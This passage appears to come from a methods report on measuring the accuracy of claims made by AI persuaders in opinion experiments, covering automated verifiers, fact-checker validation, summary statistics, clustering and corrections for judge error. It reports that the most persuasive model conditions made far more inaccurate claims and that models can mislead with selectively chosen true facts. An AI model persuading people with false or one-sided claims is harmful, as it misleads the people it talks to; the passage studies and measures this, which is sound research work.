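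A verifier may also be older than the persuader it checks. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* ran its experiment in July 2026 with gpt-5.6-terra as the persuader, a newer model than the core study's verifier. If researchers used the old verifier to check claims from such a model, it could rely only on search results for any event after its training ended, while the persuader's training data might include that event. Newer search models may well do better, but researchers cannot assume that the old verifier's validation applies to them.

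Participants' judgments of accuracy can't replace the verifier's. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which compared AI with debating champions and other skilled persuaders, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked participants whether their conversation partner had "lied or made things up". The answers were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that the automated check had rated inaccurate (correlation 0.05). The researchers conclude that people largely couldn't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

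A very noisy verifier would also produce a low correlation, even if participants were excellent judges. But if the 2026 verifier was about as accurate as the one in the core study, whose ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers, correcting for its errors raises the correlation only from 0.05 to 0.05 / 0.84, or 0.06. The researchers' interpretation therefore looks right, provided that the 2026 verifier was not much worse than the earlier one.

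The table compares how persuasion studies have established what is true. A dash means unknown, not absent.

| Study | Extractor | Verifier | Scale | Cutoff | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024 | — | Professional fact-checker, 128 claims | True, misleading or false | None needed | The rating was itself human |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o | gpt-4o-search-preview | 0–100 | Above 50 | Two professionals, 198 messages |
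| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | — | AI model | — | — | Professional fact-checkers; politically balanced lay groups |
| Costello and colleagues, 2026 | — | Search model from Perplexity | 0–100 | Average scores reported | — |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Automated, model — | Automated with web search, model — | — | — | — |

Scores from two studies are not directly comparable, even when both use the same scale. An average of 77 from a Perplexity model may not mean the same as an average of 77 from gpt-4o-search-preview, because the models may use different search engines, receive different instructions and use the middle of the scale differently. Having both models rate the same thousand claims would show how much their ratings differ.

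### True claims that mislead

All of these procedures check whether a statement is true, but a model can mislead people without making any false statements. David Rand, a senior author of both the core study and the election experiments, told Waldron that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission".

A model arguing that net zero will be painless might say that British emissions have halved since 1990 while the economy grew substantially. Both claims are true, so a good verifier would score them in the nineties, and the conversation's accuracy score would be close to perfect. But the model might not mention that much of the fall came from closing coal-fired power stations, which a country can do only once, or that the official figure leaves out emissions from making imported goods. A listener could then reasonably conclude that cutting the remaining half will be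 as cheap as cutting the first.

Framing can also make a single true sentence misleading. "The policy doubled the risk" may be true when the risk rose from one case in a million to two. "Crime has risen since 2014" may be true only because 2014 was an unusually quiet year. A careful verifier might take a few points off such claims, but the core study's instructions are to rate veracity, so a verifier that gave the claims 100 would be following the instructions correctly.

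Rating claims one at a time makes the problem worse. In the net zero example, the misleading step is the inference from past savings to future ones, which may not appear in the model's text. Even if the model writes "so the rest will be just as easy", the extractor may discard those words because they are a prediction. The verifier then checks each fact without the others. Omissions can be detected only in the argument as a whole, so averaging the scores of individual claims can't measure them.

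Adding a category for misleading claims helps a little. The fact-checker for Costello, Pennycook and Rand rated 127 of 128 claims as true, one as misleading and none as false. Such a category can catch a claim that misleads by itself, such as the doubled risk, but not a one-sided selection of true claims. Only one person rated the claims, so the result doesn't show how often two fact-checkers would agree on what is misleading. They may well agree less often than they would on whether a claim is true, because they first have to agree on what a listener needed to know.

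Another approach is to ask questions with known answers and check which answers people choose after the model has argued its case. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with one correct answer out of two. A model then argued for the answer the researchers assigned it, right or wrong. They didn't need a verifier, because anyone who switched to the wrong answer had been misled, whatever mixture of true and false statements the model used. When participants got no feedback on their answers, a model that had argued only for wrong answers persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for a model that had argued only for right answers. The researchers treat the two as equally persuasive.

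A true conclusion doesn't guarantee that the claims supporting it are true. In one of the published conversations, a human adviser used mistaken reasoning to convince a participant of the correct answer. This would count as a success in Jones and colleagues' design, though it could fail a claim-by-claim check.

The design doesn't carry over directly to political opinions, but many questions that bear on them have correct answers. On net zero, researchers could ask participants before and after the conversation how much of the fall in emissions came from closing coal plants, or how counting imports changes the figure. If a model's claims are all true but people's answers still move away from the facts, the model has misled them, and the size of the shift measures how much.

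Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) point out that much existing political advocacy is itself selective or misleading, so AI should be compared with the persuasion people would otherwise encounter. They ran the same automated check on messages from human persuaders and found that some models were more accurate on average than the humans, while others were far less accurate. To compare omissions fairly, raters would need to read a neutral briefing on the issue, then review transcripts from both kinds of persuader, with the speaker's identity removed, and list what each side left out.

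## Turning claim ratings into one score per condition

The verifier produces thousands of ratings for each condition, and researchers have to reduce these to one number to compare prompts or models. Depending on the method, the same ratings can give an accuracy of 75% or 55%.

### Four summary measures

A condition has *N* conversations, of which *K* contain at least one claim. Conversation *i* contains *n*ᵢ claims, of which *a*ᵢ score above 50. For example, suppose a condition has two conversations. The model makes 2 claims in the first, both accurate, and 20 in the second, of which 10 are accurate. So that we can also calculate a mean score, suppose every accurate claim scores 90 and every inaccurate one scores 20.

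| Measure | Formula | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean veracity score | Sum of all scores / Σ*n*ᵢ | 1,280 / 22 = 58.2 |
| Pooled share of accurate claims | Σ*a*ᵢ / Σ*n*ᵢ | 12 / 22 = 54.5% |
| Conversation-average share | (1/*K*) × Σ(*a*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ) | (100% + 50%) / 2 = 75% |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation | (1/*N*) × Σ(*n*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ) | (0 + 10) / 2 = 5 |

The pooled share gives every claim the same weight, so the second conversation counts ten times as much as the first. It is the probability that a claim picked at random from the condition is accurate. The conversation average gives every conversation the same weight, so it describes what the average participant heard. (Researchers can average the mean veracity score by conversation too, which here would give 72.5.)

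The gap between the two shares has a simple form:

pooled share − conversation average = covariance of *n*ᵢ and *a*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ, divided by the average *n*ᵢ

In the example, this is −2.25 / 11, or −20.5 percentage points. If accuracy were uncorrelated with the number of claims, the covariance would be zero and the two shares would be equal. In persuasion experiments, the conditions with the most claims have often been the least accurate, which pulls the pooled share below the conversation average. The gap can also be small, as in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, where the pooled share was 95.7% and the conversation average was 96.2%.

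Hackenburg and colleagues used the conversation average when they compared models and prompts. This suits the design because the software assigned conversations, not claims, to conditions. It also prevents one very long list of statistics from dominating the result. But a conversation with a single claim scores either 0% or 100% and counts as much as a conversation with thirty, so the measure is noisy for prompts that produce few claims.

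Any average also hides how errors are distributed across participants. In the transparency study, 1,081 of the 1,448 conversations that contained claims had no claim that the verifier rated inaccurate (every claim scored above 50), while 83 had an accuracy below 80%.

### Conversations without claims

The conversation average leaves out conversations without claims, which probably removed about a quarter of the conversations in the core study. The regressions that estimate how persuasion post-training affects accuracy have 23% to 28% fewer degrees of freedom than the matching regressions for the number of claims. In samples this large, the degrees of freedom nearly equal the number of conversations analysed, and the most likely reason for the difference is that some conversations contained no claims.

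The losses must have differed between prompts. In the second round of conversations in Study 1, where GPT-4o was the only persuader, it made an average of 7.98 claims per conversation under the information prompt and 0.88 under the deep canvassing prompt. If claims were distributed randomly across conversations, about 41% of the deep canvassing conversations would contain none, compared with almost none of the information conversations. The published standard errors imply that claims were more clustered than that, so the true figure for deep canvassing was probably higher.

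Excluding conversations without claims can bias a comparison between prompts, even though the software assigned the prompts at random. Suppose half of all participants demand evidence, which pushes the model towards obscure claims. Under either prompt, 70% of its claims are accurate with these participants and 90% with the others. Under the information prompt, the model makes claims to everybody and scores 80%. Under the deep canvassing prompt, it makes claims only to people who demand evidence and scores 70%. Deep canvassing looks 10 points less accurate, although the model was equally accurate under both prompts with each kind of participant. Random assignment made the full groups comparable, but the exclusion left a different mix of participants under each prompt.

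The bias could also run in the other direction, if a model under a sparing prompt states only the facts it is most likely to get right. Researchers should at least report the proportion of conversations excluded from each condition. The transparency study did, and the proportions differed somewhat even though the chatbot had the same instructions in every condition. In the control group, 27 of 509 conversations (5.3%) contained no claim, compared with 11 of 494 (2.2%) and 14 of 497 (2.8%) in the two groups that saw a disclosure. Exclusions this rare can hardly distort the result, but losing 40% of the conversations from one group and almost none from another could.

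The number of inaccurate claims per conversation avoids the problem, because a conversation without claims simply counts as zero.

### Two overall figures from one study

Across all three studies, Hackenburg and colleagues report a mean veracity score of 77 and describe 81% of claims as accurate, which leaves 19% inaccurate. Later in the paper, when they compare their most persuasive conditions with the average, they give that average as 16.0% inaccurate.

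Part of the explanation is probably that the comparison with the most persuasive conditions leaves out the first round of conversations in Study 1, which used a different set of issues. The average of 5.6 claims per conversation given alongside the 16.0% is consistent with this. Across all the conversations, 466,769 claims from more than 91,000 conversations gives an average of at most 5.1. Removing the first round, which averaged about 3.9 claims, raises that to roughly 5.6.

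The first round contributed about 90,000 claims, or a fifth of the total. Those claims alone would raise the inaccurate share from 16% to 19% only if about 31% of them were inaccurate. That is possible, since many of the models in that round were small, and roughly 30% of the claims from one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, were inaccurate in Study 2. But the first round also included GPT-4o and the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, so 31% looks high for the round as a whole.

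Weighting could account for the rest. If the 81% is a pooled share and the 16.0% is an average across conversations, we would expect the first figure to look worse, because the conversations with the most claims tended to be less accurate. Study 3 supplied about a quarter of the conversations outside the first round but more than 40% of the claims, and many of those claims came from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, one of the less accurate persuaders.

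A third possibility is that the researchers counted conversations without claims as 0% inaccurate instead of excluding them, which would lower the average. If a quarter of conversations had no claims, the average would fall from 19% to about 14%.

The paper's methods section explains how the researchers averaged the persuasive effects in this comparison, but not how they averaged the inaccuracy. Their analysis code is public, so somebody could find out by recalculating the 16.0% each way. Until then, the 16.0% is best compared only with the figure for the most persuasive conditions, which presumably comes from the same calculation.

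### What the cutoff does

Three of the four measures depend on whether a claim that scores exactly 50 counts as accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues count it as inaccurate, and *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* does the same. In the latter study, 545 of 12,681 claims scored 50 or below, and 284 of those scored exactly 50.

| A claim counts as accurate if it scores | Share of accurate claims |
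|---|---|
| Above 20 | 98.0% |
| 50 or more | 97.9% |
| Above 50 (the rule used) | 95.7% |
| 90 or more | 70.0% |

Changing the cutoff from "above 50" to "50 or more" cuts the share of inaccurate claims from 4.3% to 2.1%. Lowering it further barely changes the share, because only 12 claims scored between 21 and 49. Most of the remaining low scores were zeros (241 claims). When the verifier didn't score a claim above 50, it tended to give it a 0 or a 50. Its instructions offer no way to answer "I can't tell", so many of the 50s may mean that.

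A better summary would report three groups: 95.7% above the midpoint, 2.2% exactly on it and 2.1% below. The same verifier scored the claims in the core study, so it would help to know how many claims in each condition scored exactly 50.

The mean veracity score needs no cutoff, but it doesn't distinguish many small errors from one large one. Ten claims that all score 90 have a mean of 90, as do nine claims that score 100 and one that scores 0. Under the usual rule, only the second set contains an inaccurate claim.

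The two measures have mostly moved in the same direction. In Study 2, Hackenburg and colleagues tested two kinds of persuasion post-training on Llama models. Selecting the reply that a second model predicted would be most persuasive lowered the mean score by 1.8 points and the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Training on earlier conversations that had persuaded people raised the mean by 3.7 points and the share by 4.9 percentage points. The researchers report that their findings on accuracy across models are substantively the same with either measure.

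### Shares and counts

The percentage of claims that are accurate and the number that are false can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose one model makes 2 claims, one of them false, and another makes 30, three of them false. The second model is more accurate, at 90% compared with 50%, but its listener has heard three times as many false claims.

The most persuasive conditions in the core study differ from the average on both measures, but by very different amounts. To find these conditions, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict attitude change from the study, the persuading model, the post-training, the prompt and the use of personal information. They predicted each conversation's effect from data that excluded that conversation, then selected the 500 conversations with the highest predicted effects. These conversations moved attitudes by an average of 15.9 points,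 against 9.4 points across all conditions in the comparison.

In the 500 conversations the persuader made 22.5 claims on average, of which 30.0% were inaccurate, against 5.6 claims and 16.0% for the average condition. (The version of the paper that Hackenburg and colleagues posted as a preprint in July 2025 gives 22.1 claims and 29.7%, a difference too small to matter here.) The inaccurate share is a little under twice the average. Multiplying the two figures gives the approximate number of inaccurate claims:

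- most persuasive conditions: 22.5 × 30.0% = 6.8 per conversation
- average condition: 5.6 × 16.0% = 0.9 per conversation

By this measure the listener heard more than seven times as many inaccurate claims and over three times as many accurate ones, about 15.8 instead of 4.7. The multiplication is exact only if each percentage is a share of all the claims in its condition. If the percentages are averages across conversations, and the conversations with more claims were less accurate, both results are somewhat too low.

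The choice of measure depends on its purpose. Someone deciding whether to trust a particular claim from a chatbot needs the share. A regulator estimating how many falsehoods a campaign spreads needs the count, multiplied by the number of people the campaign reaches. The count also rises with the length of the conversation, which participants partly control. In the transparency study, people who learned of the chatbot's persuasive intent talked for longer and heard an average of 8.9 claims, compared with 8.0 in the control group, although the chatbot made about two claims per message in both groups. Reporting claims per message alongside claims per conversation shows how much of the difference between groups comes from conversation length.

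### Why claims are not independent

Each of these measures also needs a standard error. The simple formula for a percentage gives one that is too small, because claims from the same conversation resemble each other. For example, a model that invents a study in its second message may well cite it again in its fourth.

Statisticians call such a group of related observations a cluster, and they describe the resemblance with the intraclass correlation, *ρ*. It is 0 if two claims from the same conversation are no more alike than two from different conversations, and 1 if all the claims in a conversation are accurate or inaccurate together. With *n* claims in every conversation, clustering multiplies the squared standard error by

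1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*

Suppose a condition has 100 conversations with 20 claims each, and 80% of the claims are accurate. Treating the 2,000 claims as independent gives a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 2,000), or 0.9 percentage points. If *ρ* is 0.2, the multiplier is 4.8 and the standard error rises to 2.0 points. The 2,000 claims then carry about as much information as 417 independent ones.

A cluster-robust standard error gets to the same place without an estimate of *ρ*, by measuring how far whole conversations stray from the overall share. Take four conversations with 10 claims each, of which 10, 9, 7 and 4 are accurate. The overall share is 75%, so we would expect 7.5 accurate claims in each, and the deviations are 2.5, 1.5, −0.5 and −3.5. Their squares add up to 21. The standard error is

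√(4/3 × 21) / 40 = 13.2 percentage points

where 4/3 is a correction for the small number of conversations. The formula for independent claims would have given 6.8 points, about half as much. (Four conversations keep the arithmetic short. In real use the method needs dozens of clusters to be reliable.)

When all conversations have the same number of claims, as here, treating each conversation's share as a single observation gives the same answer. The conversation average therefore accounts for this kind of clustering automatically, which is another reason to favour the choice that Hackenburg and colleagues made. We can also use it to check their most persuasive conditions. In the worst case, each of the 500 conversations would be either entirely accurate or entirely inaccurate. The standard error of a 30% average would still be only √(0.3 × 0.7 / 500), or 2.0 points, so similarity between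 claims in the same conversation can't explain the difference between 30% and 16%.

Correcting for clustering sometimes makes little difference. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports a 95% confidence interval, clustered by conversation, of 95.3% to 96.1% for its pooled share. The interval would be almost exactly the same without clustering.

Accuracy in that study ranged from 83.5% to 99.3% across the 60 issues. Even for the issue with the fewest claims (69), the standard error from chance alone would be about 2.4 points, so an issue at 83.5% is at least five standard errors below the overall share. Some issues evidently lead the chatbot to make less reliable claims, or are harder for the verifier to check. An interval clustered only by conversation doesn't account for this variation between issues.

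A multilevel model can include both. In its simplest form, it describes the accuracy of a conversation as

accuracy = *a* + *b* × *T* + issue effect + error

where *T* is 1 under one prompt and 0 under the other, *b* is the difference between the prompts, and the issue effect is a random amount shared by all conversations on the same issue. The transparency study used a model of this kind for attitudes, though not for accuracy.

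To see how much the number of issues can matter, suppose the average accuracy of issues varies with a standard deviation of 5 points, and conversations on the same issue vary with a standard deviation of 25. If a condition has 2,000 conversations spread evenly over *J* issues, the standard error of its average accuracy is

√(5² / *J* + 25² / 2,000)

This is 1.7 points with the 10 issues in the first round of Study 1, and 0.6 points with the 697 issues in Studies 2 and 3. An analysis that didn't account for the issues would give 0.6 points in both cases.

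The larger figure is the one to use for estimating how accurate a model would be on political issues in general. A comparison between two prompts tested on the same issues is more reliable, because an issue that produces less accurate claims lowers both averages and mostly cancels out. The choice of issues still matters to the extent that the prompt's effect varies from issue to issue. Differences between issues are not guaranteed to cancel when comparing studies that used different ones.

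## Checking the verifier against people and correcting its errors

With thousands of conversations in each condition, chance accounts for little of the difference between two accuracy scores. The verifier's errors are a bigger worry, because they don't shrink as the number of claims grows. A verifier that wrongly rejects one true claim in ten will do so whether it rates 100 claims or 466,769. Researchers have to compare its ratings with human judgment to find out how large such errors are.

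### Two fact-checkers and 198 messages

Hackenburg and colleagues hired two professional fact-checkers through the KSJ fact-checking project and the freelance marketplace Upwork. Both reviewed the same 198 messages. They counted the checkable claims in each message, scored each claim from 0 to 100, and gave the message an overall score. The average of the two fact-checkers' scores for each message correlated with the verifier's average score for that message at 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 0.88).

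| Accuracy scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Fact-checker A and the verifier | 0.69 |
| Fact-checker B and the verifier | 0.84 |
| Average of A and B, and the verifier | 0.84 |
| Fact-checker A and fact-checker B | 0.67 |

The two professionals agreed with each other less than B agreed with the verifier. They probably differed on how wrong a half-true claim is. Carelessness by A is a less likely explanation, because A was the one whose claim counts closely matched GPT-4o's.

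If the human scores are this noisy, the verifier's correlation with the right answer may be higher than its correlation of 0.84 with the two people's average score. Suppose each person's score is the right answer plus an error, and the two people's errors are unrelated. A correlation of 0.67 between their scores then implies that their average correlates with the right answer at √(2 × 0.67 / 1.67), or 0.896. If the verifier's errors are also unrelated to theirs, its correlation with the right answer would be 0.84 / 0.896, or about 0.94.

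That last assumption is doubtful because the fact-checkers and the verifier may have missed the same sources. If they made the same mistakes as a result, the correlation would be higher even though neither was more accurate.

### What a correlation of 0.84 leaves open

If the verifier scored every message 15 points lower than the fact-checkers did, the correlation between their scores would be the same, but claims that deserved a 60 would count as inaccurate. To learn whether the overall figure of 81% accurate claims is too high or too low, we would need the average difference between the fact-checkers' scores and the verifier's. The supplement plots each fact-checker's scores against the verifier's but doesn't give that average.

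The researchers also spread the sample evenly over accuracy scores from 0 to 100, which raises this correlation just as the even spread of claim counts raised the other one. Such scores have a standard deviation of 28.9. The published standard errors suggest a figure of roughly 20 for GPT-4o's ordinary conversations. If *k* is the ratio of the two (20 / 28.9, or 0.69) and the verifier's typical error is the same at every score, the correlation *r* becomes

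*r* × *k* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*² × *k*²)

With *r* = 0.84, this gives 0.73. The researchers still had a good reason for their choice, because a random sample of GPT-4o's messages would have contained few false claims, so it would have been a weak test of whether the verifier can catch them.

A third limitation is that the correlation compares whole messages, while the main results depend on individual claims. If a message contains one true claim and one false claim, and the verifier swaps their scores, the message's average score is still correct. The fact-checkers also scored the claims on their own lists, which may differ from the extractor's. The exercise is therefore a useful test of the extractor and verifier together, but it doesn't show how often the verifier rejects a true claim or accepts a false one.

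Finally, every message came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, in the second round of Study 1, so the 0.84 is no evidence that the verifier treats all models alike. It is also only weak evidence that the verifier treats all prompts alike, because the sample was not balanced across the eight prompts used in that round, and messages with eight or ten claims probably came mostly from the information prompt.

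*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* has the same limit. It relies on the 0.84 figure and reports no new human check of gpt-5.6-terra's claims.

### Correcting for known error rates

Researchers can correct the measured share of accurate claims if they know how often the verifier makes each kind of mistake. This requires its sensitivity, the share of true claims it rates accurate, and its specificity, the share of false claims it rates inaccurate.

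Take 1,000 claims, of which 900 are true, and a verifier with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80. It rates 855 of the true claims accurate (95% of 900). It also rates 20 of the 100 false claims accurate, because it catches only 80. The observed share is therefore 875 out of 1,000, or 87.5%, although the true share is 90%. In general,

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

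Solving this for the true share gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the formula gives (0.875 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.675 / 0.75, or 90%. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade other models' answers.

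The verifier's sensitivity and specificity also determine whether the uncorrected share is too high or too low. The two kinds of mistake cancel out when the true share equals (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), which is 80% here. The verifier understates a model's accuracy when the true share is above that point and overstates it when the share is below. For example, a model with a true share of 60% would score 65%.

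The denominator of the correction, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that rates claims at random. When the error rates are the same in two conditions, the observed difference between them is *J* times the true difference. In our example *J* is 0.75, so the observed difference is a quarter smaller than the true one, but the conditions are still ranked correctly.

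The sensitivity and specificity of the core study's verifier are unknown, but its published scores limit what they could be. If *J* is positive, the observed share always lies between 1 − specificity and the sensitivity. The observed shares for individual models ranged from 40% for Qwen1.5-0.5B, the smallest, to 89% for GPT-4o in Study 3. If the verifier's error rates were the same for all models, its sensitivity must have been at least 89% and its specificity at least about 60%.

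By the same reasoning, error rates estimated in one study can be wrong for another. Suppose the verifier had a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80 in the core study, and we used those rates to correct the 95.7% in the transparency study. The result would be 0.757 / 0.75, or 101%, which is impossible, so the verifier's sensitivity for gpt-5.6-terra's claims must have been higher than 0.95.

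### When error rates differ between conditions

So far we have assumed that the verifier makes mistakes at the same rate in every condition. Now suppose that a second condition also has a true share of 90%, but its claims are more obscure and the verifier fails to find sources for more of the true ones. Sensitivity falls to 0.85, and specificity stays at 0.80. The observed share is

0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 78.5%

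The first condition scored 87.5%. The verifier has produced a 9-point difference between two equally truthful conditions. This is about as large as the effect of the information prompt in Study 3, which lowered GPT-4.5's accuracy by 10 points. Even if the second condition were slightly more truthful, at 92%, it would score only 80% and appear clearly worse.

This is differential error. When persuaders are mostly accurate, it matters more that the verifier recognises true claims equally well in both conditions (equal sensitivity) than that it catches false ones equally well (equal specificity). If 90% of claims are true, a 10-point fall in sensitivity lowers the observed share of true claims by 9 points, while a 10-point fall in specificity raises it by only 1 point.

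Correcting both conditions with the first condition's error rates widens the spurious difference from 9 points to 12, because the formula divides it by *J*. The second condition's corrected share is then (0.785 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.75, or 78%. With its own sensitivity, the corrected share is 0.585 / 0.65, or 90%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies this problem when researchers estimate a judge's error rates once and reuse them for several models. In one set of simulations, the true difference between two models was 5 points and *J* for the first model was 0.3. As *J* for the second model rose from 0.3 to 0.6, the estimate corrected with shared error rates became more biased. At 0.6, the corrected estimate was further from the truth than the uncorrected scores.

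Fiedler also tested real judges. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and two larger models judged whether the answers were correct. The table gives *J* for each combination.

| Subject | Judge | *J* for Gemma 3 | *J* for Qwen 2.5 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | −0.12 (−0.25 to 0.02) |
| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | −0.03 (−0.14 to 0.08) |
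| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | −0.29 (−0.46 to −0.13) |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | −0.35 (−0.51 to −0.19) |

In biology, both judges were far better at grading Qwen's answers than Gemma's, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models gave the wrong result, with high confidence, about which was more accurate. Uncorrected scores could also mislead. In maths, the two models' true accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts put the less accurate model 4.6 points ahead.

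These judges graded exam answers, so the figures can't be applied to a verifier that checks political claims by searching the web. But they show that one judge can have very different error rates for two models doing the same task, a possibility the core study's validation couldn't test.

Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model, along with the difference between the values and its confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero rules out shared error rates. An interval that includes zero doesn't establish that error rates can safely be shared, since it may be wide only because the researchers checked few answers. The interval for Mistral Large in maths includes zero but is also compatible with a difference of 0.25.

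### Combining a few human labels with many automated ratings

Researchers can also correct a score without estimating sensitivity and specificity at all. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures the verifier's average error on a small sample that people have labelled, then subtracts that error from the score for the full dataset:

corrected share = verifier's share in all claims + (human share − verifier's share in the labelled sample)

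For example, suppose the verifier rates 87.5% of 20,000 claims accurate. People check a random 200 of them and find 182 accurate (91%), while the verifier had rated 177 of the same 200 accurate (88.5%). The verifier was 2.5 points too low on the sample, so we add 2.5 points to its overall figure and get a corrected share of 90%. The same method works for average veracity scores, which don't need a cutoff.

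A later version, PPI++, adjusts how much the automated ratings count:

corrected share = human share in the sample + *λ* × (verifier's share in all claims − verifier's share in the sample)

Setting *λ* = 1 gives the original method, and setting *λ* = 0 uses only the human labels. Researchers choose the *λ* that gives the smallest standard error. A poor verifier gets a *λ* near zero, so the result is never much less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone.

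The two approaches make different assumptions about where the labelled claims come from. In the table, people labelled claims from condition A only, and researchers use those labels to correct the verifier's results for all three conditions.

| Condition | True share | Sensitivity | Observed share | Rogan–Gladen | Original prediction-powered method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.95 | 87.5% | 90% | 90% |
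| B | 60% | 0.95 | 65% | 60% | 67.5% |
| C | 90% | 0.85 | 78.5% | 78% | 81% |

Specificity is 0.80 throughout. A smaller share of claims is true in condition B than in A, but the verifier's error rates are the same. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives the correct result for B, which is the main reason Lee and colleagues prefer it. The prediction-powered method adds 2.5 points when it should subtract 5, because the verifier's average error depends on the share of claims that are false. Both methods fail in condition C, where the error rates have changed.

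Condition C is the serious concern in persuasion experiments, and the only remedy is to label claims from every experimental condition being compared. Once researchers have those labels, prediction-powered methods are the better choice because they are more precise. In Fiedler's simulations, the 95% confidence intervals from PPI++ contained the true difference close to 95% of the time, even when *J* was low or differed between models.

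The Rogan–Gladen formula can greatly reduce precision. If people label *m* random claims from condition A, the squared standard error from the human labels alone is 0.09 / *m*. When the number of automated ratings is very large, the variance formula that Lee and colleagues derive gives about 0.104 / *m* for Rogan–Gladen, so the estimate would be slightly more precise without the verifier's 20,000 ratings. With PPI++, the squared standard error is 0.048 / *m*, and human labels alone would need nearly twice as many labeled claims to match it. Rogan–Gladen can be more precise than human labels alone when the verifier is more accurate or the true share is closer to 50%.

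### Drawing the validation sample

A validation sample should contain claims from each prompt and model that the researchers want to compare. Nineteen models and eight prompts could give up to 152 combinations, far too many to label properly, so it makes sense to start with the comparisons that the main conclusions depend on. For the core study, this would include comparing the information prompt with the other prompts for GPT-4.5 and for both versions of GPT-4o.

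Within each condition, researchers could randomly select conversations and then one claim from each. The share of these claims that people judge accurate estimates the average share of accurate claims per conversation, which is the measure Hackenburg and colleagues report. Taking one claim per conversation also avoids labelling claims that resemble each other. If people labelled five claims from each conversation and the intraclass correlation were 0.2, they would need 1.8 times as many labels for the same precision as with one claim per conversation.

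It is a good idea to label extra claims that the verifier rated inaccurate, since they are rare and most of the disputes will be about them, but researchers must then weight each claim by how common its rating is in the full dataset. In condition A, the verifier rated 875 of the 1,000 claims accurate and 125 inaccurate. If people label 100 claims from each group, they will find that about 98 of the first hundred are true, and 36 of the second. Without weights, the sensitivity appears to be 98 / 134, or 73%, and the specificity 64 / 66, or 97%. The real values are 95% and 80%. Using the unweighted values to correct the verifier's results would put the share of true claims at about 120%, which is impossible.

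About 97.7% of the 875 claims rated accurate are true, as are 36% of the 125 rated inaccurate. Weighting these rates by group size gives 855 + 45 = 900 true claims out of 1,000, or 90%. The core study's sample would also need weighting, because the researchers selected messages partly by the verifier's scores.

Raters should see the claims exactly as the verifier received them, without the verifier's scores or the name of the condition. A rater who knows that a claim came from a model with a reputation for inventing studies may look harder for faults in it. Raters should judge each claim as of the day of the conversation and have the option to answer "can't tell". Having them label the extracted claim again after reading the original message would show whether the extractor had changed the claim's meaning.

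Human mistakes also end up in the correction. Lee and colleagues treat human labels as the truth and assume people either agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. The core study's fact-checkers often didn't agree. Suppose a rater mislabels 5% of true claims and 5% of false ones in condition A. The rater calls 140 of 1,000 claims false, but 45 of those are true. If the verifier makes its mistakes independently, its specificity will appear to be 56% instead of 80%, and the corrected share will be 86% instead of 90%. At best, the correction gives the share the raters would have found by checking every claim. Two raters per claim, with a third to settle disagreements, would reduce the problem.

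How many labels would a comparison need? Suppose the true shares are 90% in one condition and 85% in the other, and we want an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The number of labels in each condition is then about

7.85 × (*V*₁ + *V*₂) / 0.05²

where *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the squared standard errors for a single label in the two conditions, and 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and chance of detection. Suppose also that sensitivity is 0.95 and specificity 0.80 in both conditions (which the researchers would not know beforehand), that people label one claim per conversation without mistakes, and that the automated ratings are numerous enough to add no error of their own.

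| Method | Human labels per condition |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 680 |
| Rogan–Gladen, error rates estimated separately in each condition | 690 |
| Original prediction-powered inference | 430 |
| PPI++ with the best *λ* | 340 |
| Weighted sample with extra labels for claims rated inaccurate | 280 |

The last row assumes that about 30% of the labels go to claims the verifier rated inaccurate, although these make up only an eighth to a sixth of all claims. Detecting a difference of 2.5 points would take about four times as many labels in every row.

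A smaller sample is enough to detect a large differential error. Researchers would need about 140 true claims from each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in sensitivity from 0.95 in one condition to 0.85 in the other. If 90% of claims are true, that means labeling roughly 155 claims per condition. They could label this sample before deciding whether the full comparison is worth the effort.

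Labeling 340 claims in each of two conditions would take one person 57 hours at five minutes per claim. Hackenburg and colleagues probably paid for at least that much work. If their 198 messages were spread evenly from 0 to 10 claims each, every fact-checker scored nearly 1,000 claims, all made by the same model. That many labels could have tested a 5-point difference between two prompts if half of the claims had come from each prompt and each claim from a different conversation.

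## How accuracy changes when the prompt asks for facts

Some differences between prompts in the core study are much larger than 5 points. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to persuade with facts and evidence, it made roughly three to four times as many claims as it did under their other prompts, and the verifier rated a smaller share of those claims accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% to 62%.

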